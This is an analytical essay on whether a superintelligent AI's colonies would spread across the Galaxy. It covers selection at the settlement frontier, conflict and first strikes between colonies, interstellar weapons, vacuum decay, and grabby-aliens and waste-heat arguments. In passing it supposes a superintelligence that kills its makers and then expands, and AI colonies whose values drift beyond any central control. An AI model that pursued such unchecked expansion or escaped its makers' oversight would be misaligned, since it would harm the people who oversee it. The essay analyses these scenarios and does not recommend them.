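Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out where this selection would lead. He assumes that colonies are independent, that their preferences vary or can mutate, that technology has stopped improving, and that an empty star goes to whoever reaches it first. He calls the probes seeds. A colony grows for s years and then launches seeds that fly a distance x at speed v, so a generation takes T = s + x/v years. In simplified notation, the number of seeds that survive the flight is

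G = R(s) / (C × A)

R(s) is the colony's resources after s years, C is the amount of resources needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive. C is higher for faster and tougher seeds.

Hanson finds that colonists at the leading edge travel at the greatest average speed, x/T, that keeps G at 1 or more. If G were above 1, some colonists could trade part of that growth for speed and pull ahead.

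In the running case, suppose a colony that has grown for 500 years can launch enough probes for 100 to survive, and that its industry doubles every 50 years. It could launch about 332 years earlier, when its industry was a hundredth as large, and still expect one survivor. Each step would then take 268 years instead of 600, and the front would move 2.2 times as fast. A lineage that launched early would leave the others behind, and its descendants would have no surplus probes to give up.

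Competition therefore pushes the leading edge to the point where each colony only just replaces itself. In the branching model, a lineage that averages exactly one new colony per existing colony always dies out eventually. Individual lineages at the front would keep failing, and others from just behind would replace them.

Success at the front would also depend heavily on building tough seeds. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a flight, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Hanson also finds that colonists with the preferences that selection favours wouldn't leave the solar system until economic growth there had slowed, since launching earlier would mean missing out on that growth.

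In 2008 Hanson gave a less mathematical account of the colonists' lives in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He expects them to spend almost nothing on luxuries and to use up each star's most accessible resources as quickly as they can, without regard for what happens there after they launch their seeds. Most of the seeds die on the way. Those who fall behind take desperate risks to catch up, because cautious laggards leave few descendants near the front.

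He describes a limited period in which a central power could prevent all this. While the economy around the Sun is growing quickly, the centre can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun any colony that breaks away. When growth slows, the centre loses that advantage, and a colony moving outwards fast enough is soon beyond its influence.

Life well behind the front could be very different from life at the front. If colonists put everything into the race, they would leave abandoned colonies and dead seeds, which Hanson compares to a forest after a wildfire. But a lineage can stay competitive while leaving a few settlers at some stars. Those settlers could resettle the abandoned stars around them, and Hanson assumes a developed colony could easily hold off invaders. The values that prevail in the interior would then depend on which settlers the racers happened to leave, and competition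 at the front would have little effect on that choice.

In the running case, the race to the far edge of the Galaxy lasts at most 4.5 million years, after which no empty stars are left to claim. The settlers who stayed behind could then hold the Galaxy for billions of years, so their goals matter much more in the long run than those of the racers.

Hanson sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. This modest claim seems reasonable. For one AI's colonies, the assumption most open to doubt is that nobody can enforce claims to empty stars. If the colonies had drifted in other respects but still followed an inherited rule about which of them could settle each star, they would not race each other to settle them.

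### Expanding now and pursuing other goals later

Even if selection fills the frontier with colonies that expand as fast as possible, those colonies need not value expansion for its own sake. Agents with other goals can compete as hard as anyone while the race lasts and turn to those goals once they are safe from rivals. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits Carl Shulman with the first version of this argument, in 2012.

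Carrying instructions about what to do after the race could put a lineage at only a tiny disadvantage, because they would add very little to the large store of knowledge a probe already needs to build an industry. If they slowed the lineage by one part in a billion, it would reach the far edge of the Galaxy less than two days late, after a journey of 4.5 million years. That delay would eventually matter in an endless universe of empty stars, but within a galaxy it is far smaller than the differences that luck would produce.

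To keep up, a lineage would have to put off its own projects until the end. If it spent an extra 60 years on them at each star, it would be about 6,800 light-years behind when its rivals reached the far edge. It would also have to preserve its goal for thousands of generations without acting on it, and a mutation that deleted the goal would not harm the lineage during the race. Good error correction could prevent this, so Shulman's reply works best for AIs whose copying is already reliable enough to limit selection.

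The reply doesn't rule out that everyone, patient or not, must use most of their resources to keep up. The energy needed to accelerate a probe rises without limit as the probe approaches the speed of light, so a colony that wants to beat a fast rival may have to use far more energy than the rival did, though each additional unit of energy adds less speed than the last.

| Probe speed (share of c) | Energy per kilogram, compared with 0.1c | Time to the far edge in the running case |
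|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.5 million years |
| 0.5 | 31 | 3.9 million years |
| 0.9 | 257 | 3.83 million years |
| 0.99 | about 1,200 | 3.83 million years |
| 0.999 | about 4,200 | 3.83 million years |

These figures leave out fuel for braking, which would make high speeds require even more energy. Going from 90 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes about 16 times as much energy and shortens the crossing by only 0.2 per cent, because each colony still spends 500 years on industry. Competitors would do better to launch earlier or send more probes.

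How much they would burn depends on how much the extra effort helps. Suppose two colonies each own half of one group of stars and compete for a second group of the same size, and each wins a share of it in proportion to the resources it burns. Each does best to burn half of what it owns. They split the new stars equally and end up 25 per cent poorer than if they had agreed to that split without a contest. If a colony that burned ten times as much as its rival won only about a quarter more stars than the rival, each would burn just 5 per cent of what it owns. The limit on speed makes this second case more likely for energy spent on acceleration, but the first could still apply to building more probes, particularly if many are lost on the way.

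### When competition decides the outcome

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming, which nobody chose for humanity as a whole. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory.

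He identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent such a future. They are a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no government) × P(no strong coordination, given no government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

A galaxy that has lost its unity has no government, so the first factor is 1. If strong coordination were 80 per cent likely to fail and there were a 30 per cent chance that defenders had no great advantage, the probability of an evolutionary future would be at least 24 per cent. These inputs are only illustrations, but dismissing the possibility would require being very confident that strong coordination would succeed or that defenders would have a great advantage.

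Coordination without a government sometimes works. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They enforced the system themselves, since anyone whose spot had been taken would notice at once. But neighbouring colonies would need more than a century to notice a violation and respond, and by then the violator might have launched its own probes. An AI's colonies would still have the advantage of starting with the same rules and knowing a lot about how their neighbours think.

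A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because a colony could ignore its competitors without losing its star. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, who could keep their way of life because farming peoples had no ships able to reach them. But even perfect defences protect only what a colony already holds. If a colony preferred a quiet life, faster neighbours could take all the empty stars around it.

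## Whether separated colonies would destroy one another

Once all the stars near a colony are claimed, it can expand only by taking stars from other colonies. Even a colony that doesn't want more stars has to consider what its neighbours might do. Phil Torres, who writes about the risk of human extinction, argued in 2018 that war between such colonies would be extremely hard to avoid.

### Torres's argument

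Torres made the case in the journal *Futures* and summarised it in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, then unpublished, inspired the argument. According to Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020), a review of the book, Deudney would ban space colonisation and limit other activity in space to purposes that protect the Earth, such as nuclear security.

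According to the argument for conflict, evolution, technology and culture would change settlers until they could no longer read one another's intentions, and might even doubt that the others were conscious. Without trust, they would face what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. If one colony arms itself for defence, its neighbour can't be sure it isn't preparing an attack, and so arms too. This can lead to war even if neither wants it.

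The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people escape this trap by submitting to a ruler with a monopoly on force, whom he called Leviathan. Torres replies that no ruler could police colonies around different stars, because help would arrive far too late. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, 20.4 light-years away. Deterrence would fail too, since a victim with billions of possible attackers couldn't tell whom to punish. Weapons have also often outpaced defences. A colony that merely feared an attack would then have a reason to strike first.

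*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) reconstructs the argument premise by premise and finds it shows that settlers without a Leviathan can't rule out a catastrophic war, but not that one is likely. The post adds that isolation should make conflict rarer, because Hobbes's trap requires rivals who compete for the same scarce resources, and colonies 200 light-years apart have little to compete for. This is a good answer for distant colonies, but in the running case the nearest neighbours are 10 light-years apart and may have just finished competing for the same stars.

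### Ćirković's reply

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković replies to Torres that natural selection made people fight over territory and favour their kin, and that minds which no longer reproduce biologically would lose these drives. This is the weakest part of his reply if the colonists are AIs. An AI can want its neighbour's star for the energy, and the security dilemma requires only that both sides want to survive. A race for empty stars would also subject the colonists to natural selection again.

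His point about diversity is better. Even if an AI could have almost any goal, a galaxy of AIs needn't contain every goal, because AIs with some goals would defeat those with others. In his example, an AI that maximised spaceships would quickly defeat one that maximised paperclips. But the survivors would be very good at fighting, which gives us little reason to expect peace.

Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars with those that ancient empires coped with. He thinks Torres's fears become even slightly realistic only where messages take millennia. He is right that a settlement on Mars wouldn't have to become an enemy. The comparison with empires is less convincing, because a Roman army could reach a rebellious province within months,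 while reinforcements in the running example take a century to reach the next star.

His strongest argument is about plunder. Defenders would have their supplies and industry around them, and could destroy everything of value except the star before they lost the system. Attackers would also have easier targets, because even if settlers held 99 per cent of the Galaxy's stars, a billion would remain undefended. These conditions would remove most of the economic motive for long-distance war, although the undefended stars might all be far from a crowded colony. Ideological crusaders would find it easier to send propaganda or hostile software by radio than to send an army.

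Finally, he dismisses weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy from converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. But an attacker could kill the inhabitants without scattering the stars. Blowing apart an Earth-sized planet takes about 10^32 joules, so destroying one at each of 100 billion stars would take about a sixty-millionth of his figure.

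Torres is right that no distant authority could stop an attack in time and that colonies couldn't be certain of one another's intentions. But how far an AI's colonies would diverge depends on how well they preserve their values. The claim that deterrence must fail depends on what the weapons can do.

### When it makes sense to strike first

Ćirković's reply deals well with greed but says little about fear. Suppose a colony has one neighbour, which will destroy it at some point with probability *q* if it does nothing. If the colony strikes first, it survives only if it destroys the neighbour's ability to retaliate, which happens with probability *s*. Striking first improves its chance of survival if

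s > 1 − q

If the colony puts the risk of attack at 10 per cent, it should strike only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of disarming its neighbour. If the neighbour has hidden its weapons so well that the chance of disarming it is 50 per cent, the colony should wait unless it thinks the neighbour is more likely than not to attack. In the running case, a colony has about ten stars within range. Even with a 99 per cent chance of disarming each neighbour, it would have only a 90 per cent chance of disarming all ten. If it attacked just one, it would give the other nine a good reason to attack it.

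The two probabilities are linked, because a neighbour that is easy to disarm knows this and has more reason to strike first. Each colony's fear increases the other's when first strikes work, but even very suspicious colonies can leave one another alone if such strikes would fail.

*Colder War*, an essay on nuclear strategy, lists four conditions that made a first strike compelling early in the Cold War. Attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nobody could guard against them, and nobody could detect them early enough to act. Physics determines whether these conditions hold between stars.

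### Three ways to attack a galaxy

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between neighbouring galaxies. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, and each belongs to a civilisation that uses all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. Three kinds of weapon seem possible.

The attacker could combine the output of many stars into laser beams carrying 10^35 watts. A planet would receive no warning, since nothing travels faster than the beam, and would be destroyed within about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says microseconds, but his own figures give a millisecond.) The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict the target's movement over 5 million years. It could do this well enough to hit stars and planets, but not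 a habitat that changes course at random. Wiblin therefore expects a cautious defender to move its people and industry into billions of habitats scattered between the stars.

The attacker could instead launch solid projectiles at close to the speed of light. These can carry sensors and steer towards a moving habitat, but they give the defender time to react. The defender can make a projectile miss without destroying it, using a laser to blind its sensors and boil off part of its surface, which pushes the projectile sideways.

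An invasion fleet must also carry the fuel to brake at its destination the whole way, and its exhaust would make it visible for thousands of years before it arrived. It would then face the industry of an entire galaxy and could not be resupplied.

Wiblin concludes that wars between galaxies strongly favour the defender, so he expects each galaxy to remain with whoever settled it first. Even a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by using its own galaxy than by invading another. He makes exceptions for attackers who value destruction for its own sake and for defenders who haven't prepared.

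### The error about lasers

An anonymous web page, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes nine objections to Millidge's essay. The most serious concerns focusing. Every laser beam spreads, and the smallest spot it can make has a radius of about

r = 1.22 λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the transmitter. Millidge assumed that a transmitter thousands of kilometres wide could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. The critique puts the necessary width at 10^14 to 10^15 metres.

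The objection is right, but the critique's own formula gives a much smaller figure. For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres requires a transmitter about 10^11 metres wide, two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is still roughly 100,000 times wider than a 1,000-kilometre transmitter, whose beam would spread to a radius of 29 million kilometres by the time it arrived.

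A beam this wide that delivered 10^35 watts would still destroy the Earth in less than a day. A planet can't move out of the way, so a blurred beam is nearly as deadly to it as a sharp one. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a post on a personal blog, also concludes that lasers would not work as weapons between galaxies, but the beam in its main example is a thousand times too wide and therefore a million times too faint.

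Transmitters spread across a galaxy wouldn't need to synchronise their light waves during a battle, because separate beams that arrive at the same place still add their power. This answers another objection in the critique, that such synchronisation would be impossible. Deflecting a projectile would also take far less energy than the projectile carries. According to the critique, deflection takes a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules to push a million-tonne projectile sideways at 25 metres per second, but at 90 per cent of light speed that projectile carries about a million times as much.

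Several other objections are correct. Gravity bends light around a black hole and can concentrate it on the far side, so a black hole makes a poor shield. Invaders could brake with magnetic sails instead of fuel, although the sails would glow. According to the critique, the main conclusion is still probably correct, and it does hold without a tightly focused laser. Poorer focusing weakens the attack, and defenders stay safe by scattering and moving, which works against either kind of beam.

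### Neighbours ten light-years apart

A divided expansion would put potential enemies much closer together. At 10 light-years, a 1,000-kilometre transmitter can focus its beam to a radius of about 115 kilometres, so focusing is no longer a problem. When the beam arrives, the attacker's information is 20 years out of date instead of 5 million. A colony that used many such transmitters to direct its star's whole output at a neighbour could blow apart an Earth-sized planet in about a week.

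Habitats would be harder to hit, but that might not be enough to protect them. If the attacker doesn't know where they are, it can sweep its beams across the whole area. Melting rock to a depth of one metre takes roughly 5 billion joules per square metre, which gives the following times.

| Area swept | Attacker's power | Time to melt a metre of rock everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| A star's surroundings out to 5 times the Earth–Sun distance | One star like the Sun | About nine months |
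| The same, out to 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance | One star like the Sun | About 30,000 years |
| The disc of a whole galaxy | 10^35 watts | About 1 billion years |

A colony that keeps everything near its star for the sunlight could therefore lose everything to one determined neighbour within a year. Ten neighbours acting together could destroy everything there in a month. A colony that had also scattered habitats and weapons through the cold outer parts of its system would probably keep most of those.

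Projectiles give less warning over shorter distances. If the defender sees the launch, the time between that sighting and the impact is

warning = distance × (1/v − 1)

with the distance in light-years, the speed *v* as a share of light speed and the warning in years. The energies in the table come from *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*.

| Projectile speed (share of c) | Energy per kilogram, as TNT | Warning at 10 light-years | Warning at 2.5 million light-years |
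|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107 kilotons | 90 years | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5 | 3.3 megatons | 10 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.9 | 28 megatons | 1.1 years | 278,000 years |
| 0.99 | 131 megatons | 37 days | 25,000 years |
| 0.999 | 459 megatons | 3.7 days | 2,500 years |

A defender that misses the launch may have only minutes to respond. The critique of Millidge allows about 4,000 seconds to deflect a projectile first seen one light-hour away at 90 per cent of light speed. But the light that reveals the projectile takes 3,600 seconds to arrive, which leaves only 400. The defender's beam needs about half of that time to reach the projectile, and must then push it sideways at nearly 500 metres per second to make it miss by 100 kilometres. Based on the critique's own estimate of the energy required, this would still take only about a 60,000th of the projectile's energy. The real danger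 is a large volley, because a colony could launch a thousand-tonne projectile at 99 per cent of light speed with less than two thousandths of a second of its star's output. A defender would need outposts far from its star to see such a volley in time.

Invasion also becomes more practical, since ships travelling at only a tenth of light speed need far less fuel to brake. But the defender could have 90 years to prepare, and the fleet would have to fight an industrialised colony with only what it had brought.

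Between near neighbours, a laser attack meets most of the conditions in *Colder War*. It can come from several directions, it is devastating to anything on a predictable orbit, and nobody can see it coming. The attacker still has to destroy everything that could hit back. A defender with a surviving weapon in the outer system could retaliate without having had any warning, as long as it knew who fired, and the retaliation could arrive 20 years after the first shot. With about ten neighbours and a beam that points back to its source, the attacker would usually be easy to identify, so Torres's doubt about identification is much weaker at this distance.

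Peace therefore depends on how well each colony has prepared. A mature colony with scattered weapons should be able to deter its neighbours, but a new one can't. In the running case, a new colony spends 500 years building its industry on a few bodies whose orbits its parent knows. Throughout that time, the parent could destroy it with very little risk.

### Dangers that no colony could defend against

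A few hypothetical dangers, unlike weapons that strike one star at a time, would not leave the rest of the Galaxy intact. The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that settling more stars protects a civilisation from local disasters, but points out that it also creates more places where somebody could start an unstoppable one. With 100 billion settled systems, one century would carry as much of that risk as 100 billion centuries with a single system.

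Self-replicating machines are the least speculative weapon that one colony might use to destroy another, since any expansion by probes requires replicators. But they travel slower than light and have to defeat each colony they reach, so prepared colonies could fight them. Strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter made of quarks, might convert whatever it touched into more strange matter if it were more stable than ordinary matter. Nobody has found any. It would also have to travel from star to star, so colonies might detect and deflect it. Faster-than-light travel could allow attacks without warning over long distances, but there is no good evidence that it is possible.

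Natural explosions aren't a good model for a galaxy-wide weapon. According to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, a gamma-ray burst can be lethal across 2 to 10 kiloparsecs (about 6,500 to 33,000 light-years). But it does most of this damage by destroying ozone, which an AI wouldn't need.

Vacuum decay fits Ord's argument best. It would spread at light speed, so no colony could see it coming or stop it. It requires empty space to be metastable, meaning that its current state lasts a very long time but could collapse into a more stable one. Ćirković calls this pure speculation and criticises Torres for writing as though it were established. Cosmic rays collide at far higher energies than any human accelerator reaches and haven't triggered vacuum decay, so a colony would have to do something that doesn't happen naturally. Damon Binder's estimate of the chance that mature technology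 could trigger it is only one person's judgement, but the possibility is hard to dismiss.

If vacuum decay is possible, even very low rates of misuse are dangerous. The next table shows how soon we should expect a colony to trigger it in the running case, if colonies act independently and nothing inside them prevents it.

| Chance of a trigger per colony per year | Time until one is expected | Stars settled by then |
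|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | About 17,000 years | 230,000 |
| 10^-12 | About 115,000 years | 26 million |
| 10^-15 | About 1.1 million years | 2.6 billion |
| 10^-20 | About 1 billion years | 100 billion |

Ćirković mentions that some risk analysts consider a man-made risk acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk. That natural risk is traditionally put at about 10^-8 a year, the chance of an asteroid ending humanity. For 100 billion colonies to meet this standard together, each would have to keep its risk below 10^-19 a year.

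No colony would use vacuum decay to win a war, because the decay would destroy that colony too. A colony would be more likely to trigger it by accident, through a threat that goes wrong, or because it wants everything to end. Torres imagines settlers who come to believe that the best way to end suffering is to kill everyone who can suffer. That seems a very unusual view for an AI's colony to reach, but among billions of colonies with drifting values, a single one that reached it might be enough to destroy the rest.

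### Patchwork, conquest or collapse

If most colonies survived long enough to scatter their weapons, the most likely result would be many stable domains, with borders close to those set during the race for empty stars. The AI's descendants would occupy the Galaxy but not act as a single agent. Distrust would still use up resources, since habitats in the outer system would get less sunlight and each colony would have to maintain weapons even if it never used them.

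If older colonies attacked younger ones before they could defend themselves, the expansion would probably continue. Suppose each colony would found ten lasting colonies in peacetime. Wars could then stop the expansion only by destroying 90 per cent of the new colonies before they launched probes of their own, and the winners would have a motive to resettle the ruins. Successful attacks could also restore unity by force. If the AI at the Sun were willing to use its lasers, it could enforce its veto on a colony's first launch anywhere within 250 light-years. Beyond that distance, it would need loyal older colonies to fire on its behalf.

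Expansion would stop completely only if nearly every colony feared its daughter colonies too much to found any, and selection at the settlement front would favour colonies willing to take the risk. Of the dangers considered here, only vacuum decay could undo the whole expansion after it had succeeded, because it would easily overtake the front and leave nothing to resettle.

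## What the empty sky shows

If other planets have produced superintelligences, some of those machines may have had billions of years to expand as predicted. Olson (2016), in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, argues that even if advanced aliens tended to renounce all worldly gain, a species that designed an AI carelessly could set off one of the largest visible phenomena in the universe. Hart and Tipler argued from the absence of aliens on Earth. More recent work extends the argument to other galaxies, none of which looks settled.

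### The grabby aliens model

In Hanson and colleagues' 2021 model, grabby civilisations appear at random across the universe, but none can begin inside space that another already holds. Three parameters determine the pattern.

One parameter is a power, n, which sets how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time. It comes from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 idea that life had to complete several "hard steps", each of which would on average take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Doubling the available time then doubles the chance of completing one hard step, and multiplies the chance of completing six by 64. Biologists use the same mathematics for cancer, which typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell.

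On the few planets that complete every hard step, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, so gaps in Earth's history give a rough count. Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 hard steps, while the 1.1 billion years remaining suggest about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle value for n and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

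Another parameter sets how often grabby civilisations arise. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin. Humanity hasn't begun to expand and may never do so, but they think the date is still usable evidence. Similarly, someone on a strange planet who knows how high they could jump has learned something about its gravity, even if they never jump.

The last parameter is the speed of expansion, which they estimate from the fact that we see no alien territory. Suppose a civilisation starts to expand a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. At a tenth of light speed, its light arrives nine billion years before its probes, so anyone living here has a very long time to see it coming. At 90 per cent of light speed, the gap is only 111 million years. Most fast civilisations whose light has had time to reach us would therefore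 have arrived too, and humans could not have evolved here to look for them.

If grabby civilisations expand at half the speed of light and n is six, more than three-quarters of new ones could already see another, usually as a region that looks much wider than the Moon. Our empty sky is therefore evidence for faster expansion, and strong evidence against speeds below about a third of light speed. Yet on average, earlier grabby civilisations already hold a third to a half of the universe by the time a new one arises.

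The probes in the running case would be conspicuous by this standard. When spreading between galaxies, they would spend nearly all their time in flight, so their front would advance at close to a tenth of light speed. If many alien AIs had expanded at that pace, we could probably see some of them.

### Why humanity seems early

Hanson and colleagues offer the model as an explanation for why humanity seems to have appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times longer. If planets around those stars can produce advanced life, and this takes several hard steps, nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future. With six hard steps and planets that stay habitable for over a trillion years, humanity is among the first 1 per cent to appear. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity is among the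 first 11 per cent.

Grabby civilisations would explain why humanity appeared so early. Once they have filled the universe, nobody new can evolve in empty space, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have evolved before then.

### What the model takes for granted

The model cannot show that civilisations want to expand, because it includes only those that do. Hanson and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to spread into new territory when they could. They add that such local processes rarely all stop at once without wide coordination, and they consider individual motives mostly irrelevant where selection operates.

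The model also does not assume that a civilisation stays united as it expands. It predicts the same pattern whether the expansion comes from a singleton with one goal or a billion mutually hostile colonies, provided that the front moves at the same speed. Confirming all its predictions would be strong evidence that some civilisations' descendants spread, but no evidence that they kept their founders' values or acted as one.

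The model also leaves open how likely a given civilisation is to expand. The data constrain how often grabby civilisations appear, but that rate depends on both the number of civilisations and the share that become grabby, and the data can't separate the two.

Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilisation in our Galaxy's entire past only if fewer than one in 10,000 becomes grabby. For us to expect one that is active now, the share would have to be below one in ten million, if civilisations last a million years. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would probably expand should therefore expect the Galaxy to be empty and shouldn't be troubled that it is.

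### Objections to the model

The puzzle of earliness depends on hard steps and on long-lived planets. Small stars have drawbacks, such as violent flares and planets that always keep the same side towards their star. If these drawbacks make advanced life impossible around small stars, and life had only one or two hard steps to pass, our date is unremarkable. Hanson and colleagues reply that such problems rule out small stars only if life has to follow a path like Earth's. For example, oceans seem to cover many planets, and most of these problems hardly matter there.

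In 2021 they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Daniel Mills and colleagues published one in 2025, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argued that complex life may have appeared late because the environment had to change first, for instance by building up oxygen, and that an innovation may look unique because the first organisms to succeed with it shut out later rivals. If they are right, the main steps could have been fairly likely once conditions allowed them, and the steep power law loses much of its support.

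A deeper objection is to the assumption that we are typical. Our date is surprising only if we should reason as if we were a random draw from all the civilisations that will ever exist, which is a version of the self-sampling assumption. Under its main rival, the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were a random draw from all the observers who might have existed, which favours theories with more observers in our position. A vast number of people in the far future would then not make our date any more surprising.

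Tristan Cook, in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), rebuilt the model with ranges of prior belief and compared several such rules, which gave very different results. With the self-indication assumption, he was almost certain that many grabby civilisations lie within the region our descendants could ever influence. With the self-sampling assumption, he was about 85 per cent confident that there are none, contrary to Hanson and colleagues. That second result reversed when he treated it as certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. The model's prediction that aliens are on their way is therefore much less secure than its explanation of why we wouldn't see fast-expanding ones.

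### How many should be visible

Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, had reached a similar view without relying on hard steps. He considered 81 scenarios that combined nine expansion speeds, three histories of when intelligent life could arise, and three assumptions about whether humanity is typical or late. The assumption about how late we are determines how common expanding civilisations can be, because if they were more common, they would have filled the universe sooner.

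The table gives some of his results for the history he considered realistic, in which gamma-ray bursts sometimes set back life, more often in the past. The second column comes from a formula in his later work and applies to births whose light has had time to reach us.

| Speed (share of c) | Share that would already have reached us | Visible if we arrived at the average date | Visible if we are one standard deviation late | Visible if we are two standard deviations late |
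|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 57 | 520 | 1,800 |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 2.1 | 19 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.4 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 34% | 0.11 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

At 90 per cent of light speed, he expected fewer than one visible civilisation in every scenario, however good the telescope. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) argues more generally that there may be nothing to see beyond the Milky Way even if life has already filled a substantial part of the universe.

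In a typical scenario, one expanding civilisation appears per billion years within a sphere 5 billion light-years in radius, which contains perhaps a hundred million large galaxies. The nearest visible one is usually at least hundreds of millions of light-years away. It is more likely to appear as a cluster of settled galaxies than as a single galaxy, because a civilisation that started far away can spread into view. Olson warns that a mixture of rare fast expanders and common slow ones could change these results considerably.

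### Looking for waste heat

Because energy is conserved, a civilisation that collects starlight must release it as heat after using it, mostly as infrared light. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would therefore be dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for this waste heat in 2015 for the Ĝ search, using infrared measurements of about 100,000 galaxies. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for the figure to exceed 50 per cent, and dust warmed by newly formed stars can produce the same glow. Olson thinks this result probably rules out his scenarios in which humanity is very late and expansion is slow. It is little evidence against his other scenarios, because in those the nearest expanders would be beyond the surveyed galaxies.

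The thresholds are also high. A galaxy where colonies captured all the light from 40 per cent of the stars would still be classed as natural. Colonies might hold only that share because many had stopped launching or died out. A galaxy that the racing colonists Hanson describes had stripped and abandoned might give off no extra heat.

Other astronomers have searched for Dyson swarms around individual stars. Project Hephaistos, by Matías Suazo and colleagues (2024), examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and found seven candidates, all small red stars. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion soon found radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggests that dusty background galaxies produced the infrared light attributed to those three stars. This kind of search would miss swarms that cover only a small part of their star, and very cold swarms, which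 radiate at wavelengths too long for the survey.

In the running case, a search of nearby stars can test only a narrow range of possibilities. The front crosses the Galaxy in a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's age, so any such expansion here would almost certainly have finished long ago, and the Sun would probably have its own colony.

### Why the Milky Way looks unsettled

| Explanation | What it requires | What it implies about an AI at the Sun |
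|---|---|---|
| Nobody arose within reach | Technological life is very rare | Nothing about whether it would expand |
| Civilisations die first | Almost none survive, and no AI outlives them | Little, once a superintelligence exists |
| They stay at home | Everyone able to expand declines | Strong evidence against expansion |
| They expand unseen | Every expansion stays small and discreet | It might spread, but leave most starlight unused |

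The explanation that civilisations are rare requires the fewest assumptions about their behaviour. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that we are so uncertain about the origin of life that we are quite possibly alone, even if the average estimate predicts many civilisations. This explanation gives no reason why an AI that started on Earth couldn't colonise the galaxy.

In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) calculate how early civilisations would have to die out for us to be alone. They assume that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets, and that each supports life for 5 billion years and produces one technological civilisation. If a civilisation lasts L years, the number in existence at any moment is L/5,000, so for us to be alone, L can't be more than about 5,000 years. Rahvar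 and Rouhani call this an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction, and it is very sensitive to those assumptions. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the bound rises to 5 million years.

Their calculation counts civilisations that exist at the same time, but probes can go on spreading after their makers have died. On the same assumptions, a million civilisations would arise over 5 billion years, and nearly all of them would have to fail to expand for us to expect an empty Galaxy. Michael Garrett has proposed that AI destroys civilisations before they can settle several planets. But a superintelligence that killed its makers could itself expand, so his proposal would explain an empty Galaxy only if the superintelligence also died or wanted to stay where it was.

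The more civilisations there were, the less plausible it is that all of them stayed at home, whether through bans or lack of interest. If three arose and each had an even chance of staying, there would be a 12.5 per cent chance that all three stayed. If a thousand arose and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of staying, there would be only a 37 per cent chance that they all did.

In a June 2026 preprint, Ivliev develops the idea of unseen expansion. He thinks the hard part is reaching the stage at which AI can run industry beyond the home planet without regular help from biological beings. His main conclusion is that no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever got that far, although his "quiet expansion filter" is easily mistaken for a claim that aliens are already here. He guesses that humanity might reach that stage in 50 to 200 years.

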